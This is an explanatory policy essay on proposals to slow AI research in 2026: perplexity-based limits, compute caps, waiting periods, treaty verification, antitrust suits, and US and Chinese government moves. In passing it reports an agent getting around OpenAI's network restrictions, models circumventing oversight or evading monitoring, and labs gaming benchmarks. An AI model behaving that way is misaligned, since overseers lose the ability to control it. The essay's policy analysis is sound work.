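On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

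A limit of this kind needs a yardstick, and OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested one eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of $p_1$, $p_2$ and so on up to $p_N$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

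A model that gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and another 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on those two words, as if it had been guessing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has stayed useful as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. In a comment included in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a METR employee points out that perplexity also falls when a lab finds a better pretraining algorithm, even if the lab uses no more chips. The employee considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

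Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the data and the idea of shared measures, but objected that perplexity does not measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scores 142.5 on a combined measure of capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the less capable model first.

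OpenAI's own figures support the objection. They show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Had OpenAI accepted a limit just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023, it could still have made most of the progress it went on to make. (OpenAI used only a small amount of test text, and Ord suspects that the way it measured perplexity explains the shape of the curve.)

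Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Across 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability at a given perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. So the limit could at most halve the pace, with a plausible range from 35% to 75% of the old speed. The true effect could be smaller, because labs would put more effort into methods the limit didn't cover.

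Kaplan also thinks labs could cheat at almost no cost by changing their training in ways that worsen the score without making the model less capable. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to words containing that letter, but it could be as capable as any other model.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that labs unable to improve pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. A perplexity limit might therefore slow progress somewhat but make the resulting models less trustworthy.

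Even with an honest, complete score, someone would still have to decide where to set the limit. After OpenAI published its figures, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. A lab could stay below a limit and still be surprised by what its model could do.

Kaplan would track perplexity alongside the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up research. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, which would count gains from any source. For example, labs could agree to limit gains on Epoch AI's index to the recent frontier trend of 16.6 points a year, which would prevent acceleration without slowing current progress. But the index combines benchmarks, and labs can train models to do badly on those too.

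### Keeping people in charge of key decisions

Some proposals concern which decisions labs leave to AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that labs report where they use AI in high-stakes research decisions and how they decide to give a model a larger role inside the company. A stricter rule would require people to make certain decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or let a new model work on its successor.

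Requiring human decisions would slow the loop only by the time people took to make them. If people took a week to decide on each new model and AI did everything else almost instantly, a lab could still go through about 50 generations in a year. If they needed two months to understand each model, the lab could go through six.

A lab in a hurry would be tempted to treat approval as a formality. Anthropic's staff already can't read all the code their agents submit, so a person's signature on a training run may be a very weak check. Requiring approval would be more effective if combined with a waiting period, which would give people time to study a model and would remove the advantage of approving it quickly.

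### If progress comes mostly from algorithms

A limit on the size of training runs would fail if most progress came from algorithms. If each run were limited to a fixed amount of compute but algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after two years labs could train a model that would originally have needed nine times the limit. A limit on how low a model's perplexity could go would restrict gains from better pretraining algorithms, but not from better reinforcement learning.

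A cap on research compute would slow automated AI research, because labs find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. Even if careful thought could replace most experiments, automated researchers would do that thinking on chips the cap covers, so only human researchers' thinking would be unrestricted.

But a cap might not stop the acceleration. In the simple model of the feedback loop, whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, $r$, not on how many chips a lab has. Suppose $r$ is 1.5, extra researchers don't get in each other's way, and a cap cuts a fully automated lab's research effort to a quarter. The first tenfold gain in efficiency then takes about 6 years instead of 1.5. The second takes less than 3 years and the third about 16 months, so progress still accelerates, but much later.

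A waiting period has nearly the opposite effect. It slows research little at first and much more once each generation is far better than the last. So elifland and romeo would ideally use both, the cap to slow research immediately and the waiting period to slow it later. If governments or labs would accept only one, elifland and romeo rate the cap as equal or slightly better, and would push for whichever was easier to get.

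## Could limits be agreed and enforced?

American labs could probably agree on limits within months if the government allowed or required it, and inspectors could check much of what the labs did. An international limit is harder, because no country can yet verify what a rival's data centres are computing. At the end of 2026, California, New York and the European Union have rules on frontier AI, but none limits how fast a company may automate its research.

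### A promise with a condition

In June 2026, Anthropic's Favaro and Clark wrote that they expected the company to slow or pause its work if its closest competitors "also did so in a verifiable manner". This is an expectation and doesn't bind Anthropic. The condition also requires well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, so a refusal by any one of them would leave Anthropic free to continue.

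Favaro and Clark add that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Even the trigger would be hard to agree on. In the summer of 2026, METR had access to Anthropic's private data and couldn't say for certain whether the company had crossed its own threshold for automated research. Rival labs, with less access and more at stake, would find it harder to agree. Deciding when to end a pause would be harder still, since nobody has a reliable test of when a model is safe enough to build its successor.

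One lab could pause alone immediately, but Favaro and Clark think that would accomplish much less than a joint pause, because it would mainly change which company was in the lead.

### Why a training run is easier to hide than a missile

Inspectors would have to check different things for different limits. For a pause in training, they would have to confirm that no large run was under way. For a cap on research compute, they would need to know what each chip was doing, and for a waiting period, which model was doing the research. In every case, they would also need a complete list of the lab's chips, including hidden ones.

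Favaro and Clark conclude that even detecting a breach of agreed limits, a lower standard than verifying compliance, is much harder for AI than for other technologies. Satellites can photograph missile silos, which have only one purpose, but a data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Anyone secretly breaking a limit might have to hide a substantial data centre, but one far smaller than the largest. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. A leading chip from 2023 does about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second during training, so a run of $10^{26}$ operations would take roughly 32,000 such chips for 90 days, and fewer with newer chips.

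Hiding a whole research programme would be harder, because labs use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. The worst case is a lab that already has the recipe, because it developed it before the pause or stole it, and needs only the final run.

### What inspectors could check

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed public study, *Verification for International AI Governance*. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that labs can spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss, and that states will use AI for secret military work that a treaty must still cover. The table gives their judgements for four kinds of agreement.

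| Agreement between states | Verifiable today? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

Caps on research compute and waiting periods would both be rules about computing in data centres. The main difficulty with such rules is that a state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but not so much that a rival learns its secrets. Harack and colleagues' proposed solution works roughly like this:

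1. While a data centre runs, trusted hardware turns its code, data and model weights into short strings called cryptographic commitments. Each string matches only the original data but doesn't reveal it.
2. The other state receives the strings.
3. The first state later loads the real data into a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected, and where neither can read the other's data.
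4. Software there checks that the data match the strings, then tests whether the work broke the rules. Only the result comes out.

This would stop a lab from swapping in innocent-looking records afterwards. It wouldn't reveal a data centre that nobody had declared, so states would still need satellites, spies and records of chip sales. Someone would also have to write a test to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, which is difficult even for an auditor who can see everything.

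The trusted hardware could sit inside the AI chips or outside them. Some leading chips already have security features that would help, but new features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Rivals would also struggle to confirm that the new features had no hidden purpose, because inspecting the whole structure of a finished chip destroys it. Separate devices on a data centre's network look more promising. Harack and colleagues think that, with focused work, such devices might be ready and installed in as little as several months, but say the cost and difficulty at large scale are unknown.

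States could also monitor compliance through resident inspectors, staff interviews and whistleblowers. These checks are quick to set up but too unreliable to support a treaty alone. Combining them with hardware checks would force a cheating state to defeat several systems at once. But many of the hardware devices don't exist yet, and none has been tested against a state determined to defeat it.

Verification may not be ready in time. Five years of work starting in mid-2025, when the study came out, would end in 2030, but the best-known forecasts put full automation of AI research in 2027 or 2028. Rivals have verified limits on weapons before, as under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, but Favaro and Clark point out that such regimes took decades to build, and write, "We don't have that long." A hurried system that caught only large violations might still be worth having,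 since labs could then cheat only on a small scale and would gain less from it.

Verification is much easier inside one country. A government can send inspectors, demand records and prosecute people who lie, and it doesn't need a neutral data centre. Limits on American labs could therefore start well before any treaty.

### Agreements between companies

Labs that want to slow down together may run into antitrust law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to compete less. A good motive may not excuse them. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous work.

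On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow progress, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

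The suit also cites July's open letter from lab employees as an early sign of coordination, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs object to private rivals choosing "collective restraint" as a shortcut, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer says that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving private agreements control its safety.

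The labs' actions since then look more like separate decisions than a deal. OpenAI stopped some training in September after an agent got around its network restrictions, and Anthropic announced a different set of delays ten weeks later. But the suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because lawyers will advise executives to say less to each other.

Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem. He wrote that the government wouldn't need to take part in the labs' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin the work. Both could be right, because they seem to mean different measures. Labs can probably publish their test methods, admit evaluators and set their own limits without a waiver, but a shared cap or a common stopping date is much closer to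 what antitrust law forbids.

An antitrust waiver may be hard to get. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), and most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Legislation would avoid much of the difficulty, because companies that obey the same legal limit haven't made a private agreement.

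### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Some critics suspect that the leading labs want limits because limits would benefit them. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics see Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy to draw regulators' attention to frontier AI while the company keeps racing to develop it. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to its own benefit.

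The usual reply is that limits at the frontier mainly restrict the companies already there. A rule that a new model must wait 90 days before doing research is a substantial burden on a lab with the strongest model. If the rule covers only frontier models, a lab that is a year behind is unaffected and has time to catch up.

The reply is weaker for rules with a large fixed cost. An established lab can afford resident evaluators, safety reports and a monitoring system that uses a fifth more computing power, but a new competitor may not be able to. Amodei also says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If all the leading labs slow equally, they stay in the same order, which is what makes the idea acceptable to them. That is a good reason to let someone other than the leading labs write the rules, though it doesn't show that the danger is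 invented.

### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, comes closest to covering automated research. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office and send it summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than the annual inference cost of one of OpenAI's heaviest users of agents.

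New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar, requiring safety plans and incident reports. The EU's code of practice helps companies comply with the AI Act, whose duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the European market. A company's duties are less clear for models it keeps internal.

In *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation* (2026), Kwon and Casper found that the rules are ambiguous about which internal systems they cover, and that they assess models at particular moments although labs keep changing them. Regulators also know far less than the companies do. Chan and colleagues, who cite their work, conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or don't specify what companies must measure. A lab could comply with all these rules without telling a regulator that its research had doubled in speed.

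Chan and colleagues want labs to send standard reports to governments and outside auditors. Each lab would report what share of its research contributions came from AI, how fast its algorithms were improving, and how it divided spending among people, experiments and running AI workers. The spending breakdown would help researchers estimate $r$, the returns to research effort. The rules would apply mainly to companies whose models are at the frontier of AI research ability, so small firms would avoid most of the burden.

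They also suggest that governments consider requiring independent tests before a lab uses a new model internally, or placing supervisors inside labs, as American regulators already do at nuclear plants and large banks. Governments could arrange with data centre operators to pause particular research jobs in an emergency. This would be much more precise than ordering a whole company to stop, provided the operator could identify those jobs.

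### Washington's voluntary approach

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Amodei wanted the order to go further and require tests for dangers including loss of control and automated research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. A review before release would come too late to govern a model's internal use.

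On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

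Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the wording, which says the controls should monitor "capabilities and alignment" during both training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways, the kind of incident that had embarrassed the labs over the summer. None of the four layers limits the pace of research or what AI may do in it, and each company finds its own auditor.

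The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as finished (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's most useful parts for pacing may be the outside audits and the companies' promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. The signatories also accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

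Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation was now much more likely. It would still need Trump's signature, and he has dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Hearings and subpoenas don't need the president's signature, so Congress may be able to find out how far AI research has been automated before it can limit that automation.

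### The power to stop a lab

Amodei wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but that power could do a lot of harm if misused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured. If each advance in AI speeds up the next, even a few months of this could give the favoured company a lead that others couldn't close.

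Amodei is asking for a power that Trump's administration could use against Anthropic, and Basu describes him as a bogeyman for Trump's movement. Amodei proposes a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A published numerical limit, a right of appeal and a requirement to apply the same test to every lab would also help. None of these safeguards would restrain a government willing to ignore its own courts.

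Lifland sees "many huge problems" with the power, and thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of measuring these risks is so poor. He supports it anyway, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risk against their own profit. His conclusion is reasonable if the power is narrow, since blocking one dangerous model for 60 days gives a government much less leverage than a general power to decide who may do AI research.

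### The United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk, but have not agreed to anything that would slow research. In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit to the United States, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two countries would also hold regular talks on AI. A hotline could help after a runaway agent crossed a border, if officials on both sides used it honestly.

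Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). An agreement like the one Bessent described would also be close to the kind that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify.

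How long American labs could slow down alone without being overtaken depends on their lead over Chinese labs. The four-month gap between the best closed models and the best open models, which are Chinese, is a rough guide to that lead. The gap in chips is much larger. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

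If experiments are the main bottleneck in automated research, China's shortage of chips could leave it further behind as research speeds up. American labs would then have more room to slow down. China would also have more reason to want a deal, since an unrestricted race would favour the side with more chips.

Amodei wants to seek coordination with China while keeping American export controls on chips. The controls may give the United States time to be careful, but they also make it harder to persuade China that a joint limit isn't another way of holding it back.

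### Pace or pause?

Amodei wants to pace development without stopping it. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because of the rivalry with China, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed this. He proposes laws that require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period and some limit on overall pace.

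The AI Futures Project supports much of that list but wants an early halt. Lifland says the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American labs should resume, but go as slowly as they could without losing and try to slow China down too.

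Much of the disagreement is about how long it will take to make very advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years, even with AI helping on safety research, and the American lead is much shorter than that.

Simple arithmetic supports Lifland on the need for a deal. Suppose American labs are four months ahead and Chinese labs continue at full speed. If the Americans stop, the Chinese draw level after four months. If the Americans go at half speed, the Chinese draw level after eight months, by which time the Americans have made four months of progress. Both policies delay the frontier by four months before the lead is gone, so pacing spreads the delay over a longer period without adding to it.

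So American labs probably couldn't slow down even for Amodei's year or two unless Chinese labs slowed down too. Chinese labs might, because they learn partly from American models and are short of chips. But a plan that depends on this needs either strong export controls or China's agreement.

The arithmetic also shows a weakness in pausing first, because a pause uses up the lead quickly. If negotiations lasted six months and failed, American labs might resume level with their rivals or behind them. They would then have almost no room for Lifland's fallback of going as slowly as possible without losing. The pause would have to persuade China fairly soon, and nobody knows whether it would.

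For that reason, if AI is still several model generations away from being able to escape control, slowing down while starting verification work and negotiations immediately seems safer than pausing now. If the next generation might be able to escape control, the lead is worth much less, because there would be little benefit in being first to build something nobody could control.

### Opposition to any slowdown

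The most powerful opponents of limits want neither a treaty nor a domestic law. On the day of the accord, Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI, and he treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. He would object to either policy because both would hold American companies back. He might still accept limits if China accepted the same ones, or if an accident turned voters against the industry.

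Other opponents doubt there is anything to slow. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Mark Riedl says the big companies are joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, says he doesn't see the cause for concern. He expects AI to keep progressing, perhaps faster, and thinks Anthropic's figures on code written by AI show only that the technology is helpful.

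They were responding to Anthropic's evidence from June, and they were right that lines of code were poor evidence of an acceleration. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is harder to dismiss, though METR's critics think AI accounts for less of the speed-up. Such sceptics have little reason to oppose the reporting that Chan and colleagues propose, because it wouldn't slow research and, if the sceptics are right, the labs' own figures would show it.
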